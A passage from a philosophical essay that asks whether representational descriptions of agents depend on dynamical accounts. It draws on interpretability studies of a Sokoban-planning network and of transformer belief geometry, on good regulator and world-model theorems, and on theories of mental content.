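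The comparison with the picture of the board also has a limit. It shows that a probe cannot predict the agent's moves from what is visible on and around a square. But when the network's state is probed, the state at each square already includes information from much of the board. A probe of that state could outperform a probe of the picture by reading where distant walls and boxes are, even if the network had not yet planned anything.

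Probes can also miss features that a network uses. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks represent simple features, which a weighted sum can read, more prominently than complicated ones. As a result, a network that has learned both an easy and a hard task can look much like one that has learned only the easy task. The easy features did affect their models' behaviour, but they worry that a researcher may not notice the harder ones without knowing in advance what to look for.

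A linear probe would miss the block's size in the imagined case where a unit and a flash sensor reveal it only in combination, because no weighted sum of their activity gives the size.

The choice of concepts hid something similar in Sokoban. Box push direction refers only to the next push from a square. If one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards, the correct label is "right", so a probe trained on these labels learns to leave out the second push, even though the network turned out to plan for both.

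### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, no longer needed probes. They looked at all 96 channels of their network and could interpret 75. In 20 channels, high activity at a square means the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. In another ten, it means the agent itself will move from there in a particular direction, and 29 more combine several directions. The team called these 59 the path channels. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

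Once they knew what the channels stood for, they could make sense of the kernels, the small tables of weights that determine how activity at one square affects the squares around it. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate a few squares of path next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other kernels extend each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue.
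3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the path. The extension kernels can carry this negative activity back along a path that has failed and erase it, which leaves room for another.
4. Channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so only the strongest stays active.

They tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one, but both stayed active when the team removed the inhibition between the channels for "down" and "right". In another level, they made the negative activity at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

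This confirmed that the network searches from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from decoded plans. It also settled whether the network generates several plans and chooses between them, which decoding had left open. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that it does not, because they found no sign that it assigned each plan a value. The kernels showed competing paths and a mechanism for selecting one.

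The new study also found that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Editing the path channels directly raised the success rate from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent for the agent's movements, but only from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent for boxes. The probes of Bush and colleagues may also have been reading from a secondary store, the cell state. When the 2025 team replaced the cell state carried over between moves with its average, their network lost only about a fifth of its performance. When they did the same to the numbers that make up the channels, the network solved no puzzles.

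Some of the network's channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others, the long-term channels, hold moves from about ten to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will leave the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. This finding about what the channels represent came from studying them over time.

The team also trained four more networks from different random starting points and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and the same kind of competition in most. But they cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason.

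### A race between two routes

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, which is better because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one usually connects box and target first, and its activity then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels are not more active for shorter routes, as they would be if their activity represented how good a route was.

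They tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, leaving two squares of each to complete, and the network chose the longer route. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter route.

A representational description in which activity stands for the value of the route would have got the first of these wrong. As with Beer's circle catcher, the outcome depended on when things happened, and no internal quantity stood for the feature that seemed to matter. But the experiment also depended on a representational description, because the team had to know which channels stood for which moves to write two nearly complete routes into the network.

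They also found out why the network fails on large boards. It had trained on small ones, and on much bigger levels the activity faded as a path grew longer. To take invented figures, if each extension passed on 90 per cent of the activity, only 12 per cent would be left after 20 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90 per cent to 108, so the activity would no longer fade, though the real network has limits that stop it growing for ever. The same arithmetic applied to the feedback loops of the Sussex robots. The original network solved zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide, and when the team multiplied the relevant kernels by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 squares wide.

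No amount of decoding on small boards would have suggested that number. But decoding did help show where to apply the number, since multiplying all the weights in the network did not work as well.

### Is an intervention already a piece of dynamics?

Researchers decoded the network's plans and established their effects on behaviour before anyone could explain how the network produced those plans. This is a serious problem for the claim that representational descriptions depend on prior dynamical accounts, since nobody yet has a complete dynamical account of this network.

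A defender of the dependency thesis can reply that Bush and colleagues did use dynamics. Intervening on a network means changing its state and observing how the state then evolves, as Sussillo and Barak did when they started their network just beside a saddle. The decoded plans also recorded how the state changed from tick to tick. On this view, the researchers learned very little from decoding alone about what the network used, and they were justified in speaking of plans only after a small dynamical analysis.

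I think this is right, but the intervention involved much less than a state-space analysis. Bush and colleagues only had to add numbers to the network's state and let it play, without knowing its equations or fixed points. If that counts as dynamics, then the dependency thesis is true of this network in a sense that most believers in representation would happily accept.

The cell states they worked on contain 6,144 numbers, which can be changed in countless ways. They chose their changes based on a hypothesis about what the numbers stood for, and used the same hypothesis to predict which route the agent would take. Someone who made the same changes without the hypothesis would have seen the agent take the long route, but would have had no reason to expect it.

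The team had two clues that an investigator of an evolved controller might lack. The designers had laid out the network's state as a grid, which suggested looking for information about a square at the corresponding position in the grid, though nobody had labelled the channels. Guez and colleagues had also shown that the agent behaved like a planner. Both clues came from the network's design and behaviour rather than from an analysis of its dynamics.

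The findings can also serve as a standard for other research without reference to the mechanism. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) uses them as a checklist for judging whether AI agents can make their own discoveries. Four of its items concern what probes should recover from the network, and four concern how the network's plans should form, for example by extending forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. An AI agent could satisfy all eight without examining the network's kernels.

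One observation from the 2024 study still needs a dynamical explanation. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This looks like a system returning to an attractor after a push, but the network might have planned again from the board in front of it. An investigator could try to distinguish these explanations by hiding the board after the push and checking whether the old plan came back.

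## Internal models derived from the task or from competence

The Sokoban researchers had to guess which concepts the network would use before they could train probes to find them. A researcher who knows exactly how an agent's inputs arise can sometimes calculate what an ideal agent would believe at each moment, and so knows what to look for before she examines the network. If the agent is competent at enough different goals, she may be able to recover a model of its world from its choices alone. Such results challenge the dependency thesis because they do not start from an analysis of the agent's internal dynamics.

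### Calculating what an ideal observer believes

Suppose a fish lives in a tank with a left and a right half. At each step it stays put with probability 0.9 and crosses to the other half with probability 0.1. A sensor then reports which half it is in, and is right 80 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the reports doesn't know at first where the fish is, so her initial belief that it is on the left is 0.5.

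The first report is "left". By Bayes' rule, her belief becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The fish may cross before the next report, so her belief falls to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the second report is also "left", it rises to

(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

A second report of "right" would have taken it to about 0.42. Even a long run of "left" reports raises it to no more than about 0.96, because the fish might have just crossed.

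The calculation uses only the fish's habits and the sensor's reliability, so it gives the ideal belief after any sequence of reports, whatever the observer is made of. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the same reasoning to predict what they would find inside trained networks.

Their networks were small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer receives a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next token at each position. Every layer reads and adds to a list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream. These transformers had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

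The training sequences came from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces a token at each step. Let η be the list of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states. After token x, the new list is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing x. The bold **1** is a column of ones, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

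One of these processes, called Mess3, resembles the fish tank but has three hidden states and three tokens. The hidden state persists with probability 0.9, and the token matches the new state with probability 0.85. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each token maps the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller region, and the next token maps that region into a smaller one still. The beliefs that can occur therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a flat slice through the 64-dimensional activity would show this fractal, although the hidden states were never given in training.

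### The fractal in the network

The team recorded the residual stream for every possible input sequence and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of activity that came closest to the ideal beliefs, a probe target derived from theory. For Mess3, the fractal appeared in the final layer, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression on 64 numbers can find patterns that mean little, so the team ran controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression trained on only 20 per cent of the data still fitted the other 80 per cent well. When the team shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from just any activity.

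Mess3 cannot show whether the network keeps more information than it needs for the next token, because the distances between beliefs match the distances between the predictions they lead to. The team therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Someone about to see the first random bit and someone about to see the second both expect 0 and 1 equally, but should expect different things later. An ideal observer of this process can be in any of 36 belief states.

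The transformer represented such beliefs separately. The distances between its representations closely matched the distances between ideal beliefs (R² of 0.95) but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The full arrangement of beliefs appeared only when the team combined all the layers. The final layer only needs to produce the next-token prediction, so it can lose distinctions that matter for later predictions.

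A result by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield implies that a recurrent network which predicts as well as possible must hold in its state everything about the past that helps to predict the future. The implication for transformers is less clear, since they can attend to earlier tokens. The theory also does not determine what form the information takes. Shai and colleagues report that Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it handled the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The team therefore had to examine the internals of trained transformers to discover that they do represent the beliefs linearly. Keenan Pepper has since found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

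The processes had only three to five hidden states. For a board game or natural language, an ideal belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it, and nobody could calculate the ideal beliefs for comparison. The team also did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions or to update the beliefs themselves. Networks that predicted better did represent the beliefs more accurately, but this correlation does not show that the representations have a consumer, which Chemero's definition requires.

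### Every good regulator

The best-known claim that competence requires a model is the title of a paper by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They considered a regulator whose actions combine with the states of a system to produce outcomes, and called the regulator successful if it minimizes the entropy of those outcomes.

All the actions that a successful regulator takes in a given state of the system must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy further, so the regulator would not be successful. The regulator can therefore use just one of these actions in each state and do equally well. The simplest successful regulator has one action for each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby called this mapping a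 model.

The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby conceded that other successful regulators need not be models, though they considered those regulators unnecessarily complex. The mapping may also carry no information about the system. If one valve position keeps a boiler safe in all weather, a regulator that never moves the valve maps every kind of weather to the same action, and by this standard it is a model of the weather. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* re-examines the paper in light of later work, including computational mechanics, the theory of prediction behind the transformer experiments.

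### Competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to the constant regulator in *General agents contain world models*, and their own theorem requires more of both the agent and the model. They define a model as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. The agent can see the state, has at least two actions, and does not choose at random. It accepts goals that are either a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

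Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent determine a model of its environment. The model becomes more accurate as the agent handles deeper goals or performs closer to the optimum.

The proof also gives a procedure for recovering the model. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and an investigator wants to find this number by questioning a competent agent. She asks the agent to press a green or a red button and then pull the lever ten times. The agent succeeds if it presses green and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than k times. The button it presses shows which outcome it is trying to achieve.

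| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As she raises k, a perfect agent presses red until k reaches 7, then presses green. It switches at the median number of openings, so she estimates the probability as 7/10. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may choose an option with half the chance of the better one. It could press either button when k is 6 or 7, but not when k is 5 or 8, so her estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

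For a true probability p, the estimate is wrong by at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

A goal with N pulls has a depth of 2N + 1, because the agent presses a button once and then returns to the lever and gets a result N times. With 100 pulls and a δ of 0.2, the investigator would find the door's probability to within about 0.05, and four times as many pulls would halve the error. The bound is less useful for rare events. An error of 0.01 is negligible for this door but is ten times the probability of a door that opens once in a thousand pulls, so an agent limited to shallow goals need not have learned about such a door.

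The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without its choices carrying any information about the probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to the evolved agents, because it requires an agent that takes on new goals when asked, and Beer's circle catcher has only the goal it was selected for.

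The team tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### A model in the choices

Richens and colleagues claim only to have shown that a model is present in the agent's policy, the rule that connects goals and histories to actions. They have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan.

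An investigator could recover the figure of 0.7 from an enormous lookup table that listed the right button for every goal and every history, even though no entry contained that number and no part of the table used it. The theorem identifies no internal states, so it does not provide a representational description. It does give an investigator a reason to keep looking, because an agent's choices depend on its internal activity, and that activity must therefore also be enough to determine the model.

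The premise is also hard to check. Since δ compares the agent with the best possible one, checking the agent's competence usually requires knowing how the environment works, which is what the procedure is supposed to reveal. The theorem is more useful as a proof that competence requires this information than as a way to discover it from scratch.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below a half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose a button would always achieve at least half the best chance, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The investigator can offer the agent a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, and its answer shows whether pʳ or (1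 − p)ˢ is larger. With these goals, the error for agents that do not choose at random shrinks faster with depth than in the original theorem.

The extension also covers agents that cannot fully observe their environment, and the theorem holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states and set no deadline, so after the first choice the agent can move at random until it has pulled the lever often enough. It may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has. The first choice must still reflect the true probability, but the agent need not keep track of where it is. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying environment.

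This makes the recovered model very different from the beliefs in the transformer experiments. An ideal observer of the fish tank knows how the fish behaves and also updates an estimate of where it is now. An agent could satisfy Cifuentes's theorem by knowing how the fish behaves, without estimating where it is now.

Richens and colleagues also suspect that some evidence from interventions is circular. Researchers often change an internal state and conclude that the agent has a world model if its behaviour adapts as though the world had changed. The team thinks this inference assumes that the agent is competent under interventions, which already amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. The Sokoban experiments seem less open to this objection, because the researchers measured how often the network adapted, and for some concepts it rarely did.

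### Reading an agent's states as beliefs

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask when an observer may treat an agent's unlabelled states as beliefs. The observer chooses a map from these states to beliefs about the environment. Whenever an input moves the agent to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be one that a reasoner could have reached from the old belief and the input.

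For example, two simple agents watch the fish tank, and each stores one number that starts at 0.5. The observer wants to read this number as the agent's belief that the fish is on the left. The first agent updates its number by the Bayesian calculation. The second moves its number 60 per cent of the way towards 1 after a report of "left", and 60 per cent of the way towards 0 after a report of "right".

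| Reports so far | Bayesian agent | Averaging agent |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| left | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| left, left | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| left, left, left | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| left, left, right | 0.56 | 0.37 |

After two reports of "left", the two agents' numbers match to two decimal places. A single report of "right" then leaves the Bayesian agent slightly in favour of the left, while the averaging agent favours the right. An observer who had recorded only the first three rows could not have told that the reading was legitimate for only one agent. To tell, she needs to know how every report changes every number, either from the agent's update rule or by tabulating the changes experimentally.

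A decoder could easily miss the failure. Across the eight possible sequences of three reports, weighted equally, a linear fit from the averaging agent's number to the ideal belief accounts for 91 per cent of the variation. The mean squared error is about 0.009, much larger than the 0.0004 for Mess3, and a rule this crude would be unlikely to reproduce a detailed fractal. But even a perfect fit at every position would not show that a transformer calculates each belief from the one before, because it can recompute each belief from the earlier tokens.

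An agent can also update consistently and still be wrong. If someone moves the Bayesian agent to a tank where the fish crosses half the time, earlier reports become useless, and the right belief after any report of "left" is 0.8. The agent still reaches 0.92 after two such reports. Virgo and colleagues allow the model that an observer attributes to an agent to differ from the agent's environment, so the observer can say that the agent misrepresents its new tank.

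### Beliefs from a set that the system never leaves

The fish-tank test uses probabilities, as in earlier work by Virgo and others on Bayesian interpretations. The 2025 theorem uses a simpler kind of belief, the set of environmental states the agent has not ruled out. A detective's belief, for example, might be a list of remaining suspects, which gets shorter as clues come in.

An agent in state x takes action r(x), and a sensor reading s then moves it to state u(x, s). Let ψ(x) be the set of possibilities that the observer assigns to x. Someone who started with ψ(x), took the same action and received the same reading could rule out some possibilities. The map ψ is consistent if ψ(u(x, s)) contains every possibility that this person could not rule out. It may also contain others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

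They call an agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of joint states of agent and environment where every state is acceptable by the observer's standard of success, and the coupled system never leaves R once inside. A basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to a given attractor, is one example of a set that a system never leaves once inside.

If the agent is in state x, its belief is the set of environmental states that R pairs with x. Because the system never leaves R, the environment's next state must be among those that R pairs with the agent's next state, so the new belief includes every environmental state that is still possible. Conversely, if these beliefs update consistently, the system never leaves R. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment, updating them and believing that it is succeeding.

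Some of these readings are trivial. A doorstop has a single state, so the belief attributed to it never changes however the door moves. Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem covers the doorstop, but see little reason to take that belief seriously. They reconcile the theorem with agents that seem to work without models by placing Beer's circle catcher between the doorstop and the detective.

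The theorem covers only deterministic systems, and according to the paper, extending it to random ones is not straightforward. Sets would also help little with the fish. It can cross at any time and the sensor can always be wrong, so neither half of the tank can ever be ruled out.

The observer also has to choose, among other things, where the agent ends, what counts as success and which set R to use. The beliefs attributed to the agent vary with R. The theorem shows which interpretations are permissible, but determining whether one of them is correct requires a theory of content.

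### Whose dynamics each result needs

| Result | Dynamics it uses | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | the process that generates the data | beliefs to look for in the network's activity |
| Richens and colleagues | the agent's choices under many goals | a model of the environment, but no internal states that hold it |
| Virgo and colleagues | the agent's updates and their coupling to the environment | permissible readings of the agent's internal states |

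The transformer experiments are the clearest counterexample here to the claim that a representational description needs a state-space analysis of the agent. The team derived the contents of the representations from the training process and found them in the network with a regression, without locating any fixed points. Belief updating is itself a dynamical system, as a dynamicist could point out, but its dynamics are those of an ideal observer, not of the network.

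However, Chemero's argument relied on agents and environments that continually change each other, and a transformer's predictions do not affect the sequences it trains on. Richens and colleagues consider agents that act on their surroundings, and they need only a record of behaviour, the weakest kind of dynamical account. But they make no claims about which internal states do what, which is how they avoid analysing the agent's internal dynamics.

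Virgo's theorem gives the dependency thesis its best support, because the beliefs it assigns redescribe the set R. It also fits the redundancy claim, since the beliefs add no predictions to the dynamics of the coupled system. But it does not support the priority claim, because R need not be the largest set that the system never leaves. Virgo and colleagues point out that a smaller one may be much easier to find, and an investigator who has found one can justify an interpretation of the agent's states within it without exploring the rest of the state space.

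## Whether a mechanism alone can fix what its states represent

Under Virgo's theorem, an observer may have several permissible readings of an agent's states and no way to choose between them. A mechanist would advise her to look inside the agent and trace how its parts connect. Bechtel holds that the arms of Watt's governor are a representation because of the governor's connections and the information they carry. If the same is true of evolved controllers, an investigator with a complete wiring diagram could write a representational description from the diagram alone, without a prior dynamical account, and the dependency thesis would be false.

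This argument fails if a mechanistic account is only a dynamical account under another name, or if a system's parts and wiring don't determine what its states represent.

### Equations with and without parts

Zednik disputes the received view that scientists use dynamical models to explain behaviour by deducing it from a general law and the particular circumstances, as they use Newton's laws to explain the path of the moon. The usual example is Haken, Kelso and Bunz's equation for two wagging fingers, in which no symbol stands for a muscle or a neuron.

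Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the underlying mechanism. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes their test as requiring that the variables correspond to the mechanism's components or to their activities, properties or organisation, and that the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components. Kaplan and Craver impose this test because accurate prediction is not enough for explanation. Nolen (2013), in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*, repeats one of their examples, a barometer whose reading predicts a storm without explaining it.

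Van Gelder's equation for the governor would pass an equivalent test for machines, since each of its terms corresponds to something that pushes or pulls on the arms. An equation can therefore be both dynamical and mechanistic.

Zednik thinks this is also true of Beer's circle catcher. In his view, equations can describe either a law or a mechanism, depending on how the scientist interprets their terms. Of Beer's sixteen equations, fourteen describe the agent's brain and two describe how the object's position changes. Beer's map of velocities shows how the object's position affects what the brain does, and the paths he drew over the map show how the agent's movement changes that position. On Zednik's reading, Beer has identified two working parts, said what each does and shown how they work together, which is all a mechanistic explanation requires. When Beer traced the map to individual neurons,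 he was explaining one of those parts in terms of its own smaller parts.

One of the mechanism's two parts is the world outside the agent. Zednik defends including it by citing Craver's rule that a mechanism includes everything relevant to the phenomenon the investigator has chosen to explain. The agent's scanning depends on how its movements change what it sees, so a mechanism for scanning has to include the falling object. Bechtel prefers to draw the boundary of a mental mechanism around the mind and brain.

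Wheeler doubted that anyone can give separate jobs to parts that continuously affect each other. Zednik answers that Beer did so by asking what the brain would do if the object stayed still. The resulting map also shows how to control the agent. Shrinking the central region where the agent stops makes it avoid more objects, and enlarging that region makes it catch more.

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, see a related obstacle in nonlinearity. In a linear system, doubling the starting values doubles the result, and investigators can study the parts separately and add up their effects. In a strongly nonlinear system, they may be unable to describe a part without describing the whole. Beer's network is nonlinear because each neuron's output levels off at 0 and 1. Zednik notes that the maps for four of its interneurons add up only approximately to the map for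 the whole brain. The approximation was still informative, so nonlinearity is a matter of degree here.

Ross objects to Kaplan and Craver on different grounds. Neurons with different ion channels can fire in qualitatively the same way, and neuroscientists model this shared behaviour with only two variables, one for whatever raises the cell's voltage and one for whatever brings it back down. Listing one neuron's channels would not explain why neurons with other channels fire the same way. Ross concludes that some dynamical models explain by leaving such details out, even though these models fail the mapping test.

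### A clock without a representation

Bechtel has proposed biological clocks as a model for explanation in cognitive science. In fruit flies, a gene called *per* produces messenger RNA, from which the cell makes a protein. The protein enters the nucleus and inhibits the gene, then gradually breaks down, and the cycle begins again. The amount of protein rises and falls about eight hours behind the amount of messenger RNA. Clocks like this one continue to run in the dark, so Bechtel concludes that they represent the time of day.

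Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, reply that a system can anticipate dawn without representing it. They let one system, y, follow another, x:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = g(y) + k[x(t) − y(t − τ)]

Here f and g are the systems' own dynamics, k is the strength of the coupling, and τ is a delay. The term in brackets pushes y until its state a time τ ago matches the present state of x. If f and g are the same, y can match exactly by running ahead of x by τ. Then y(t − τ) equals x(t), so the term in brackets is zero and y follows only its own dynamics.

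Stepp and colleagues also simulated pairs in which f and g were quite different, such as a spring driven by a chaotic oscillator, and the driven system still ran ahead of its driver. They argue that the driven system contains no model of its driver. When they replaced a rhythmic driver with a constant, like a permanent night, the driven system's rhythm broke down. Real clocks often lose their rhythm in constant conditions too, and they think a theory that says the clock represents time should explain why that representation deteriorates.

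The deterioration seems a weak objection, because a watch with a failing battery still represents the time until it stops. We could also easily redescribe the model in representational terms, calling y a forecast and the term in brackets the error in an earlier forecast. We would then be using the equations to decide which quantity to call a forecast, as the dependency thesis predicts. But the equations would be just as accurate without the new names.

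Stepp and colleagues argue that dynamical models are explanations because they cover cases nobody has observed yet, suggest experiments and bring different phenomena under one equation. Researchers have extended the finger equation to speech, coordination between people and activity in separate areas of the brain. Ross thinks this defence does not answer Kaplan and Craver's complaint, because it relies on predictive success, which they deny is enough for explanation.

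### Representation hunting

Chemero and Silberstein use the term "representation hunting" for searching a mechanistic explanation for parts to interpret as representations. They think the search nearly always succeeds, because cognitive scientists use the word "representation" so loosely that almost any mechanism contains something that qualifies. Explanations without parts contain nothing to interpret this way, so opponents of representation have a motive to prefer them.

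Chemero and Silberstein acknowledge that this creates a difficulty. They recommend using mechanistic explanation for some phenomena and dynamical explanation for others, or both for the same system. An anti-representationalist who accepts this advice again allows the hunters to look for representations. Chemero and Silberstein know of no other defence, and they approve of researchers who ignore the hunters.

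Researchers have already looked for representations in the models that Zednik discusses. He reports that Ward and Ward did so in Beer's agent in 2009. John Spencer and Gregor Schöner had done the same in 2003 for a model of infants who watch someone move a toy to a new hiding place and still reach for the old one. In that model, each location has a level of activation, and the infant reaches for a location when its activation passes a threshold. Three inputs raise the activation: the fixed layout of the task, the sight of the toy being hidden, and a trace of earlier reaches. Because the trace has its own term in the equation, it is easy to call that term a representation.

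By contrast, Chemero and Silberstein describe an experiment in which two people sit face to face and move their fingers up and down. With their eyes shut they drift out of step, and with their eyes open they fall into step without being asked. Olivier Oullier and colleagues explained this with an equation for the two people together, in which the main thing that changes is whether their eyes are open. The equation has no term for either person's internal state, so nobody could base a representational description on it.

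The dependency thesis therefore needs dynamical accounts that identify internal states and show what they do, the kind Zednik counts as mechanistic. This makes Chemero's two positions hard to combine. In 2000 he argued that representational descriptions depend on dynamical accounts, but the dynamical explanations that he and Silberstein recommend as protection from the hunters could not support such descriptions.

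### A vehicle with its plugs swapped

Even if a mechanistic account can also be a dynamical one, an investigator still has to work out what the parts represent from a description of what they do. Theories of content differ on how to do this, even for a very simple machine.

Imagine a vehicle with two wheels and a flat light sensor on each side, facing outwards. A unit inside it subtracts the right sensor's reading from the left's. If a distant lamp is at an angle θ to the left of straight ahead, the unit's activity is u = sin θ (in suitable units), which is positive when the lamp is on the left and negative when it is on the right. The unit speeds up the right wheel and slows the left one, so that the vehicle turns left at u radians per second. Turning left brings the lamp closer to straight ahead:

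dθ/dt = −sin θ

A lamp that starts directly to the left, at 90 degrees, is at about 40 degrees after one second and 6 degrees after three. The attractor is at zero degrees, where the vehicle faces the lamp.

Now someone swaps the plugs on the two wheel motors. The unit's activity is still sin θ, but positive activity turns the vehicle to the right:

dθ/dt = sin θ

The lamp's bearing, which starts at 90 degrees, now reaches about 140 degrees after one second and 174 after three. The attractor has moved to 180 degrees, where the vehicle faces away from the lamp. Does positive activity still stand for "light on the left"?

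On a correlation theory, u keeps the same content when the plugs are swapped. The philosopher Fred Dretske began with the idea that a state carries information about whatever it reliably indicates, and u is positive exactly when the light is on the left, whichever way the plugs are connected. He later added that indicating something must be the state's function, so that the state could be wrong. For Dretske, a state acquires this function when learning puts it in control of movement because of what it indicates. Swapping the plugs does not change how the unit came to control the wheels, so its content should stay the same on this version too.

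More detailed contents are less stable. When u is 0.5, the lamp is on the left but could be ahead, at 30 degrees, or behind, at 150 degrees. Suppose the vehicle begins many trials with the lamp at random angles on its left, and runs until it has almost settled. With the original wiring, the lamp's angle passes through 30 degrees on every trial that starts between 30 and 180 degrees, but through 150 degrees only on trials that start between 150 and 180. The vehicle turns equally fast at both angles, so when u is about 0.5 the lamp is five times as likely to be ahead as behind. If the plugs are swapped, the lamp is five times as likely to be behind as ahead.

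If an investigator kept the vehicle on a turntable and recorded u at evenly spaced angles, she would find the two equally likely. She can correct this by recording the vehicle while it drives, without solving either equation. A correlation theory therefore requires recordings of the agent in action, but not a state-space analysis.

### Use, history and success

For Ruth Millikan, a state's content depends on the conditions that enabled its consumer's ancestors to do what natural selection kept them for. Suppose the vehicle comes from a line of solar-powered machines that survived by reaching lamps. Turning left when u was positive helped them because there was power on the left, so "power on the left" is a plausible content for positive u. The swap does not alter this history, so the unit still correctly represents where the power is, and the fault is in the wheels.

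In another lineage, the plugs were always reversed. These vehicles run on batteries and survived because they turned away from lamps that would have overheated them. Here, a positive u more plausibly stands for "heat on the left", even though these vehicles' circuit could match that of the swapped vehicle wire for wire.

Nicholas Shea also ties content to the tasks that a system has the function of performing, but he allows that function to come from selection, learning or contribution to the organism's survival. He also requires the system to achieve the result robustly, from a range of starting points. Content then comes from the correlation or structural correspondence that explains the system's success. The attractor at zero shows that the original vehicle reaches lamps from almost any starting angle, though a few dozen trials would show this too. After the swap, the vehicle fails from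 almost any angle. Its content can help to explain its earlier successes, but its new behaviour is not yet a success to explain.

On a theory that considers only present use, a state stands for the condition in which the action it causes would achieve the agent's goal. The meaning of the swapped vehicle's positive activity then depends on its goal, although the vehicle moves in the same way on both interpretations. If its goal is still to reach the lamp, a right turn would succeed only if the lamp were on the right, so positive activity means "light on the right" and is always false. If its goal is now to escape the lamp, a right turn succeeds when the lamp is on the left, so positive activity means "light on the left" and is always true.

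### Resemblance and gloss

Structural resemblance alone does not fix what u represents. As the lamp moves across the front of the vehicle from right to left, u rises steadily, so the order of its values matches the order of the lamp's positions. But the order matches equally well if the values are assigned in reverse, with the highest value representing the rightmost position. Choosing between the two assignments requires looking at how u correlates with the lamp's position or how the vehicle uses u.

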